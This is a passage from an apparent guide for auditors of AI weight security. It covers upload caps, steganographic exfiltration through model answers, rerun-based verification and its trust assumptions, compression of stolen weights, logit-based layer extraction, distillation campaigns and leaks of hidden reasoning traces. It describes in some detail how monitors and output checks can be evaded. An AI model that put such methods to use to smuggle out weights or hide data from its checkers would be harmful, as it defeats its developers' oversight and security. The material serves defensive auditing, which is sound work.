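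Reviewing those functions takes someone who understands machine learning. A harmless-looking function that returns the weight at a given position in the file would let an engineer copy a trillion weights by calling it a trillion times. RAND gives a less obvious example, a function that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) the engineer supplies and returns the result. An engineer could also use this to extract the weights. The auditor should pick a few approved functions and have a specialist try to misuse them.

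RAND concedes that many existing workflows fit none of the three interface designs because they need full access to the weights. Examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. A company that says it has adopted such interfaces has therefore probably made exceptions. The auditor should ask for the list of exceptions early, because the people on it can still copy the weights.

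When the company needs a new copy, perhaps for a new data centre, RAND's SL3 measures require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve a fixed number of copies in advance. The measures also require two people to approve changes to sensitive code. A sample of the records will show whether the approvals exist, but not whether the approvers considered the requests. If the second person typically approves within five seconds, only one person is in effect reviewing each request.

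The auditor also has to look for ways around the rule. RAND mentions two: a command that forces a change through without review, and direct access to the files underneath the approval system. Companies often have an emergency override, which is reasonable if its use sets off an alarm and somebody reviews it the next day. The best test is to ask an engineer with the right permissions to try to make a harmless change alone.

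Hardware login keys are small devices that employees plug in or tap to prove who they are. They protect against fake login pages because they won't respond to the wrong website. RAND requires them from SL2 for access to the weights and suggests that staff use them again for any sensitive action more than about 60 seconds after the last login. This makes it harder for an intruder to take over a computer whose owner has already signed in. The weak point is usually the process for handling lost keys. If the help desk accepts a code sent by text message instead, an attacker can claim to have lost a key.

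All these checks rely on the logs, so a thief who can edit the logs can hide the theft. RAND wants developers to record sensitive actions in a system that lets users add entries but never change them. To test it, the auditor makes a log entry and asks the administrator with the most permissions to try to delete it. The auditor should also compare the logs with a record kept by a different team, such as the network team's count of data leaving the storage servers, because even a log that nobody can edit may be missing events.

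RAND also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. Many of its experts thought honeypots were ineffective, so an auditor shouldn't give a company much credit for having one.

### Checking the insiders

Insiders can do a great deal of damage without defeating any of these controls, because they already have authorized access. At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on every employee, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. To verify this, the auditor takes the list of people who can reach each copy and asks for the date of each person's last screening. Gaps are most likely among contractors and cloud staff, because another firm employs them and may have different screening rules.

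Screening has limits even when a company does it well. RAND describes states that train job candidates before they apply, and recruiters who pretend to work for someone else. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might pass documents to a supposed campaigner for openness without knowing that a foreign government will receive them. A background check done before the recruiter approached the employee would find no plan to leak anything.

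Colleagues may notice more. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. That figure covers only employees who were caught, and behaviour often looks more suspicious in hindsight. Still, it is a good reason to check whether staff can easily report concerns and whether anyone follows them up. If a company with thousands of employees received no reports last year, its staff probably don't know about the system or don't trust it.

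Exit procedures are easier to audit. The auditor takes the names of, say, 30 people who left in the past year and compares each person's last day with the time the company closed their accounts. The company should also have recovered their devices and login keys and found new owners for any automated jobs they had set up. In the invented example, nobody had found a new owner for the departed engineer's automated job, which was still copying the backup.

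The clearest proven case of insider theft at a leading AI company involved documents rather than weights. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google employee with moving trade secrets about AI from the company's network to his personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. A Reuters story in The Indian Express reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026 and that he took thousands of pages. Weights are much larger than documents, but for both, an auditor can test whether an employee could upload confidential files to a personal account and whether anyone would notice.

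### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that it found a hidden recorder in its offices. It says the engineer planted the device, and it has dismissed him. He pleaded not guilty in early November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, and no court has ruled on the charge.

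National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to prosecutors, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators think it had been there for about two days. Cameras allegedly filmed the engineer several times near the room, which he had no permission to enter. On 5 October they allegedly filmed him inside, checking behind the television, and later that day security staff found a similar device in his bag.

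Prosecutors have not charged him with spying. They argued against bail by citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes a filing that leaves open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. The judge refused bail because he thought the engineer might flee. The authorities have not publicly established that the Saudi government was involved or that it received any recording.

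OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*. This is weaker than a finding that he took nothing, and OpenAI said it while the FBI was still investigating. An auditor would ask which logs OpenAI had searched and how far back they went.

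According to The Indian Express, a court filing alleges that an engineer used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, the main target was what executives said to each other, and even the best protection for weights would not have helped. But the case also suggests a test of weight security. An auditor can sign in to such a tool as an ordinary employee and ask where the company keeps its weights, who approves access and which servers hold the backups. The answers would be very useful to a thief, and the tool's designers may never have thought of them as secret.

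Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned senior leaders and the board about lax security, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said some staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. They also said that most of OpenAI's code was in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

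OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

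The sources are anonymous, and some may have grievances, but part of their account has outside support. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

OpenAI says the shared repository contains no weights. Even if that's true, someone might be able to use the repository to reach them, because it could contain code that loads the weights or controls who may read them. An auditor at OpenAI should find out where that code is, who can change it, and whether one person could do so alone.

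## Testing whether the weights could leave over the network

A thief who reaches a machine holding the weights still has to get them out, either on a physical drive or over the network. An auditor can test the network route by assuming that a thief already controls an inference server, then checking how long sending the weights out would take and whether anyone would stop the transfer in time.

### Limits on outgoing data

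Weights are harder to send out unnoticed than most stolen secrets because they are much larger. A thief can send a list of passwords in under a second, and nobody will notice it in a company's ordinary traffic. But a server that answers questions in text sends out very little data. Ten pages of text come to about 30 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights equals the text sent in a day to 33 million users who each read ten pages.

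In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt described how a developer could cap the total amount of data leaving the data centre at a level that leaves room for answers to customers but not for the weights. If the cap works, it holds even when the thief controls every server inside the data centre.

A cap on outgoing data can keep the weights from leaving only if all the answers the model gives over its lifetime take up less space than its weights. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token took a tenth of a bit to send, the books would fit into 10 terabytes, and a cap of that size would prevent a thief from sending out the whole model.

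Ordinary text takes 30 bits or more per token, so the developer has to compress it. The developer runs a weaker model, one whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each token of the stronger model's answer, and the inner data centre sends only what is needed to correct the wrong predictions. Fabien Roger tried this with small models and got below one bit per token, but Redwood Research thought that reaching a tenth of a bit was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the eight billion books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. For a smaller model with many customers, the output would be many times the size of the weights.

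A cap of several times the model's size is still useful, because the thief would have to take over a large share of the traffic for a long time, and customers might notice odd answers. The developer can also reduce the traffic by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts inside the data centre, and by giving its own researchers computers next door so that their work doesn't have to leave either. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, guessed at a 25 per cent chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical theft, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

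An auditor should first ask where the developer enforces the limit and who can change it, since a thief who controls a server can switch off a limit that runs on it. Greenblatt's design puts the limit at the cable, where several independent devices count the bytes that pass through, and the cable can't carry more than a set amount per second.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Its systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the longer report Anthropic published with the announcement, called the control experimental and said the company might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. The limits weren't yet low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights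 before anyone noticed, but Anthropic expected them to be over time. The work had already helped the company by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems.

An auditor needs to know how high the limit was and how long a copy of the weights would take to leave at that rate, but Anthropic did not disclose these figures in either 2025 document. Outsiders have learned little more since. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still lists the limits, but its redactions hide whether they come with a caveat.

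### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues have a formula for this. Their thief controls an inference server but can't send the weights openly, because the developer inspects everything that goes out. The thief therefore hides pieces of the file in the model's answers to accounts that the thief also controls. The theft takes T days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits before compression.
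- c is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts that receive stolen data each day.
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

If the developer has probability p of detecting the thief on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing a T-day transfer undetected is (1 − p)^T.

For a 16-fold compression, the right value of c is 1/16. The paper defines c as a "compression ratio", so it is easy to enter 16 by mistake, which would make the theft appear 16 times slower with compression than without it.

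Brown and colleagues apply the formula to a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each. They assume the thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, and can use at most a tenth of the output. These limits give the following minimum times.

| What each account receives per day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
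| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the thief can send out only text and faces a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day, compression raises the chance of success from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. Sending a single image per user shortens the theft even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the machines with the most valuable weights. An auditor can check the network plan for this separation and then try to send something larger than text from those machines.

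The value of p is the least reliable part of the formula. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1 per cent because they expected a careful thief to keep the risk of detection low, but nobody has measured the real figure. They also hold p constant however much data the thief sends, so a faster theft is always safer in their formula, which can't be right for a company with an alarm on traffic volume. The formula is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular theft would succeed.

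### How small a thief can make the weights

Companies compress their models only as far as they can while still running them quickly. A thief doesn't have to run the model in its compressed form, so they can shrink the file much further, unpack it elsewhere, and repair the damage with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. They then decompressed the model and trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6 per cent, no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in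 the compressed file rather than come from the extra training.

The recovered model was less intact than its exam score suggests. Its average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it was noticeably worse at the task it was originally trained for.

The larger Qwen2-7B did worse. Its exam score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, even though it was compressed less, to about 1.5 bits per weight. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more repair training.

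Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, might shrink 160-fold. But they did not fully test the compressed model. They measured only how close its weights were to the originals, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee that a model still works. The strongest compression for which they report an exam score is about 28-fold, on the 1.5-billion-weight model, which then scored 48.4.

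A cautious auditor can assume 16-fold compression, but has to apply it to the model's size at 16 bits per weight, because that is where the experiments started. If a company already serves its model at 4 bits per weight, a thief who compresses it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks that file by only about 3.5 times. Using the size of the served file for M and 1/16 for c would count part of the compression twice.

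Making the weights harder to compress seems to help little. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights, and the compressed file grew by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also examined a defence that Redwood Research had suggested too. The server regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But a thief can undo at least some of the rearrangement. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer of a model with little effort, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. Auditors should treat both defences as ways to delay a thief at most.

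### Checking answers by running the model again

A limit on volume can't distinguish an honest answer from one with stolen data hidden in it. Simple filters can catch strings of numbers or very unlikely text, but a capable thief can produce text that looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger check, which is to run the model again and see whether it gives the same answer.

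To produce each token, a model calculates how probable every possible next token is, then uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so anyone with the same model, request and seed should get nearly the same answer. If a thief has changed some of the words to carry data, those words won't match.

In the proposed system, a gateway between the inference server and the customer logs each request, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample from the log, and the security team investigates any large differences. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. The sample can also be small. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent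 chance of including at least one of them.

Answers can also fail to match when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round numbers as they add them up, and the order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is, so two almost equally likely tokens can swap rank. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same request with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of the points in the answers, the model always continued the same way. Llama-3.1-8B, run on their own machine, did so at 99.8 per cent.

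The checker has to accept these legitimate differences, so a thief can hide a little data in them. Rinberg and colleagues measure how much by counting the tokens the checker would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the thief can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit, and a choice among four can carry two. Adding up these amounts gives a maximum that holds for any method of hiding data, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

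The tests covered four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide less than 0.5 per cent of the data that could otherwise be hidden, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The rate is below 10⁻² (1 per cent) in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent (0.01 per cent) in the list of contributions. A developer that rechecks 10 million tokens a day would get up to 100,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and about 1,000 at the second. An auditor should measure the rate on the developer's own traffic.

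The 0.5 per cent figure could also be too low for a real attack. The test prompts came from ordinary users, whereas a thief could look for prompts where the checker would accept more tokens. Rinberg and colleagues call this an open question. They also tested only the standard way of generating text, one token at a time from one model. Many companies speed this up by having a smaller model draft the tokens first, and some versions of that method would let a thief hide more data in the output.

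The bound further depends on several trust assumptions, and an auditor can test most of them:

- The gateway logs every answer that leaves, exactly as it left, and nobody can alter the log. The auditor can send 1,000 requests from outside and compare the answers received with those in the log.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the verification server will check. The auditor can ask who controls the random selection.
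- The verification server is honest, even though the thief has taken over the inference server. If the same administrator account can log in to both, a thief who has that account can defeat the check.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages.

The paper also makes inconsistent assumptions about who may choose the random seeds. In the main text, outside attackers may choose them, but in an appendix nobody hostile may choose or influence them, because a thief could pass on information through the choice of seed while every answer still matched perfectly. An auditor should apply the stricter assumption and check whether a customer can set the seed.

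A developer that wants to move from SL3 towards SL4 could add such a check without rebuilding its inference servers, but it would have to protect the verification server very well. Someone has apparently tried the scheme already, since Rinberg and colleagues thank an adviser for lessons from implementing it "in real-world settings", though they don't name the company.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 1 terabyte of weights and the service sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day. (Rinberg and colleagues use the same example but write "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. Their result is correct only if the unit is gigabytes.) Suppose also that the thief can use all of this output, and that the developer has a 1 per cent chance per day of discovering the break-in.

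| Situation | Calculation | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the answers | 1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB | 1 | 99% |
| The check leaves 0.5% of the output | 1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB | 200 | 13% |
| The same check, but the thief compresses 16-fold | 62.5 GB ÷ 5 GB | 12.5 | 88% |

Checking the answers makes a near-certain theft unlikely, but compression undoes most of that benefit by cutting the time needed from 200 days to 12.5. A developer that quotes the 200 days without mentioning compression greatly overstates its protection. The check still helps a lot, because without it the compressed file would take only an hour and a half to send.

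The most important assumption is that the thief can use every answer. Data hidden in an answer to an honest customer doesn't help a thief who never sees that answer. If the thief controls accounts that receive 1 per cent of the output, the compressed theft takes 1,250 days and almost certainly fails. A developer can therefore protect the weights much better by making it hard for one person to open thousands of accounts, and an auditor should test this by trying to open some.

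Compression matters nearly as much. If the company already serves the terabyte file at 4 bits per weight, the theft would take about 57 days with the 3.5-fold compression above, and would have a 56 per cent chance of success. If the 160-fold figure held for large models and was measured from 16 bits per weight, stealing a terabyte file stored at 16 bits would take little more than a day.

The detection rate in the example is invented. It has to come from defences other than the answer check, because the thief can send the 0.5 per cent without triggering that check. To bring the thief's chance in the compressed case back down to 13 per cent, the developer would need about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the intruder each day. The calculation also assumes that detection ends the theft at once and that an incomplete copy is nearly worthless. Neither assumption is certain, but an auditor can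 test how quickly the company would stop a transfer.

### Sending dummy weights

The most direct test is for the auditor to put a public open-weight model of about the right size on a machine with the same network rules as the inference servers, then try to send it to an outside computer that the auditor controls. A real model works better than a file of random numbers, because a scanner that looks for model files should recognise it. The staff who watch the network shouldn't know when the test will happen.

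The auditor records how long it takes for an alarm to sound and how long it takes for the transfer to stop. Data keeps leaving after the alarm until the transfer stops, so the auditor should compare the total amount that left with the size of the smallest copy of the weights that a thief could use.

The developer in the worked example sends out answers at an average of about 12 megabytes a second, so it sets a limit of 20 to allow for busy hours. During the test, an alarm sounds after 25 minutes. The engineer on duty first suspects a faulty backup, and cuts the connection after 70 minutes. By then 84 gigabytes have left, which is only about 8 per cent of the uncompressed file. But a copy compressed 16-fold is 62.5 gigabytes and would have finished leaving after 52 minutes, so the developer has failed the test against a thief who compresses the weights first. It would have passed if the alarm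 had cut the connection automatically.

The auditor should repeat the test at lower speeds, because a thief who has studied the company may know what sets off the alarm. If the alarm sounds only at 10 megabytes a second or more, a thief sending 9 can get the compressed copy out in less than two hours. Slow transfers take longer to test, but several weeks without an alarm is a finding, and it allows a rough estimate of p. If the company misses a slow transfer for 50 days in a row, p is probably below 6 per cent at that speed, and may be zero.

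A thief can also spread the transfer over many machines. Rinberg and colleagues mention a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send only 100 megabytes, which no sensible limit on a single server would catch. An auditor can test for this with only 20 machines, by sending a small piece from each at once and checking whether the company's alarm adds them up.

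An auditor can find unexplained traffic by comparing the company's own figures. For example, the devices on the cable might count 1,040 gigabytes on a day when the logged answers total only 1,000. The other 40 gigabytes may be software updates or monitoring data, but at that rate the compressed weights could leave in less than two days. The auditor should ask the company to account for the difference and then to limit each kind of traffic separately.

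The answer check needs its own test. The developer can have an inference server deliberately change a known share of the words in its answers, and the auditor can count how many answers pass before the verification server raises an alarm. If the alarm doesn't go off when 2 per cent of the words are wrong, the developer can't rely on the 0.5 per cent bound.

Anthropic says outside experts simulate attacks on its systems to check its safeguards, but its 2025 report gives no results for the limits on outgoing data. A company could publish how much of a dummy file got out before the transfer stopped, and this would not help a thief much if the company kept the alarm settings secret.

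### Marks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark, a hidden mark in a model's weights, can help to trace a stolen copy. The developer encodes a message by changing some of the weights slightly, too little to noticeably affect the model's answers. If every server's copy has a different message, the message in a stolen file points to the server it came from.

Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit message containing a time and place into a single layer of a model. They spread it over many weights and added redundant bits so that it could survive some damage. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the stored bits were wrong, and the researchers could still read the whole message correctly.

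That was a mild test, because a thief who compressed the weights as the same paper describes might then train the model on a billion tokens to repair it, more than 800 times as many as the test used. Brown and colleagues tested the watermark only against further training, not against deliberate attempts to remove it. Developers still have good reason to use watermarks, since the drawbacks are small, but not to rely on them.

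An auditor can run a harder test with the developer's help. The developer puts a different mark in each of ten copies of a model and gives the auditor one, without recording which. The auditor compresses it, unpacks it, trains it further and returns it, and the security team tries to identify the copy. The team has the whole file in this test, but may not after a real theft. Reading this kind of mark requires the weights themselves, so the mark is unlikely to expose a thief who keeps them on a private server and never shares them.

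## Testing what answers and hardware give away

Without breaking into a server, anyone with an account can study a model's answers or train another model on them, and a technician at a rented data centre can try to read the weights from the machine. Limits on outgoing data don't stop either method, so an auditor has to test the customer interface and the hardware separately.

### Recovering one layer from the scores

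Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual weights from commercial language models just by sending them queries. The method depends on how a model chooses its next token. The model first reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. Its last layer, a table of weights W with h columns and one row per token, turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

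scores = W × (the h numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and a width of at most 8,192. The scores therefore can't vary freely, because each set of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. If a model had only three tokens and a width of two, each set would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. An outsider with enough points could infer the width from the fact that they lie on a plane, and could learn a good deal about W by measuring the plane's tilt.

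For a real model, the researchers sent more than h different prompts and counted how many of the resulting sets of scores were independent, meaning that none was a mixture of the others. The count stops rising at h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stopped at almost exactly the true width of 2,048. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h table, so it reveals the plane the scores lie on but not which directions in that plane the model uses as axes.

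Commercial interfaces didn't return every score. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose (logit bias). Carlini and colleagues could work out the remaining scores by combining these two features. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of its ada model for about $4 and of its babbage model for about $12. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the layer's width for about $200. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000, but did not do so.

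A thief can't run a model with only its last layer. In the largest LLaMA model, that layer would hold about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the last layer itself.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can forbid customers to use logit bias and probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough, because the best method that used logit bias alone needed fewer than four queries per score. An auditor should therefore check which features a customer can combine.

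### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

The audit should also cover distillation, which trains another model on a model's answers. Distillation transfers no weights, but it can spread dangerous abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, points out that a model trained on harmless answers about coding and cyber defence may learn skills that also help an attacker. Refusing every harmful request doesn't prevent those skills from spreading.

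On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens through millions of requests from late 2024 onwards.

| Company | Main models it allegedly copied from | Alleged purpose |
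|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, writing and legal work for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o, among others | Training Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | Coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
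| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide customers' locations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

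The allegations are detailed, but the published evidence is thin. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, but SecureWorld describes this as an inference without direct evidence. The advisory also gets at least one date wrong. It says DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1.

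The American developers have published more specific figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported attempts in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The American developers compete with the companies accused, and the agencies may have relied on the same records as the developers, so the advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

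China's Commerce Ministry replied a day after the advisory that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was common practice. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese firms. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

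The ministry is right that American companies distil too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to training his company xAI's models on the output of OpenAI's models. This is a fair reply to the complaint that distilling is improper, but it doesn't rebut the factual claims about fraudulent accounts.

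The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* describes a 90-question test in which researchers gave open-weight models the first few words of hidden reasoning from American models. For some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the original reasoning, but a DeepSeek model's were not. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". On the public evidence, large-scale distillation campaigns very probably took place, but no outsider has shown how much they contributed to the finished Chinese models.

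### The hidden reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Providers hide most of it, partly because it makes better training material than the answers alone. To avoid storing it, they send the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next request.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that in July 2026 outsiders could recover this reasoning in readable form from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers also recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials from encrypted reasoning that developers had posted online without knowing what was in it. The companies have since changed their systems.

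Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests, most of them on 24 and 25 July, from over 4,000 users. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, that the attempts weren't necessarily successful, and that it had stopped them by 28 July.

OpenAI's first repairs left a gap in compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted summary. The security firm Xint found that it could hide one model's reasoning in such a summary and get another model to return it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that Xint discovered the flaw in August and published it on 26 October, three days after OpenAI deployed a fix. OpenAI paid Xint $6,000. Xint also warned about large-scale distillation,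 which is plausible but untested because Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered.

OpenAI had already acknowledged compaction weaknesses on 30 September. If Xint's was among them, it stayed open for another three weeks. An auditor should ask when the company learned of each such flaw, when it closed the flaw, and whether it searched its logs for earlier use.

In November OpenAI announced stronger protection for its GPT-6.2 models. According to ITHome, the interface now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, discards the reasoning if someone edits the earlier messages, and stops older models from reading it. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the average success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54 per cent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9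 per cent.

At those first two rates, the 16,000 requests in July would have given the attackers 8,640 pieces of reasoning before the change and 32 after it. A low success rate is more reassuring here than for weight theft, because distillation requires many examples, while a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

### Measuring what customers can take

An auditor begins by listing every way to reach the model, including old versions, the chat website and partners' clouds, and recording what each one returns. Partners' versions need particular attention. OpenAI said in September that it still had to make sure they had the same protections as its own.

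To test what the scores reveal, the developer can put a small open-weight model behind the same interface as its commercial one. The auditor then tries the published method for finding the small model's width. If the result matches the known width, the interface reveals too much, and the auditor has learned this without extracting anything secret.

A separate test checks whether users can extract a model's hidden reasoning. The developer makes a test model include a random code word in its reasoning but never in its answers. The auditor then tries to extract the word in the same conversation, in a new one, from another account and through another model. The auditor repeats the test with features such as compaction, because fixing a leak in one place may not fix it elsewhere. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate for those kinds of attempt is probably below 0.3 per cent. The result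 doesn't cover methods the auditor didn't think of.

Per-account limits are easy to test but don't catch organised distillers. The July campaign averaged about four requests per user. Tom's Hardware also cites Anthropic as saying that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which many honest customers exceed in a morning.

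The developer therefore has to recognise that accounts belong together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. To measure detection, the auditor opens 100 accounts with the company's permission, sends related questions from all of them, and counts how many the company answers before it connects the accounts. The results might look like this:

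| How the auditor set up the accounts | Answers received before the company linked them |
|---|---|
| Same payment card and network | 900 |
| Different cards, same network | 14,000 |
| Different cards, through several resellers | 60,000, and still not linked when the test ended |

This company can catch a careless distiller, but the advisory describes careful ones. The auditor would report the third result as a failure even if the company bans thousands of accounts a week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but a count of bans doesn't measure how many distillers a company missed.

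Distillers can get a model's answers without using their own accounts, for example by buying other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that this is harder to stop than direct querying. A developer can check what its contracts allow resellers and business customers to do with answers, but it has little means of detecting a sale.

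Detection also produces false alarms. A hospital that processes records all night may look like a customer distilling the model, so the auditor should run the company's detector on a sample of customers known to be honest and count how many it flags.

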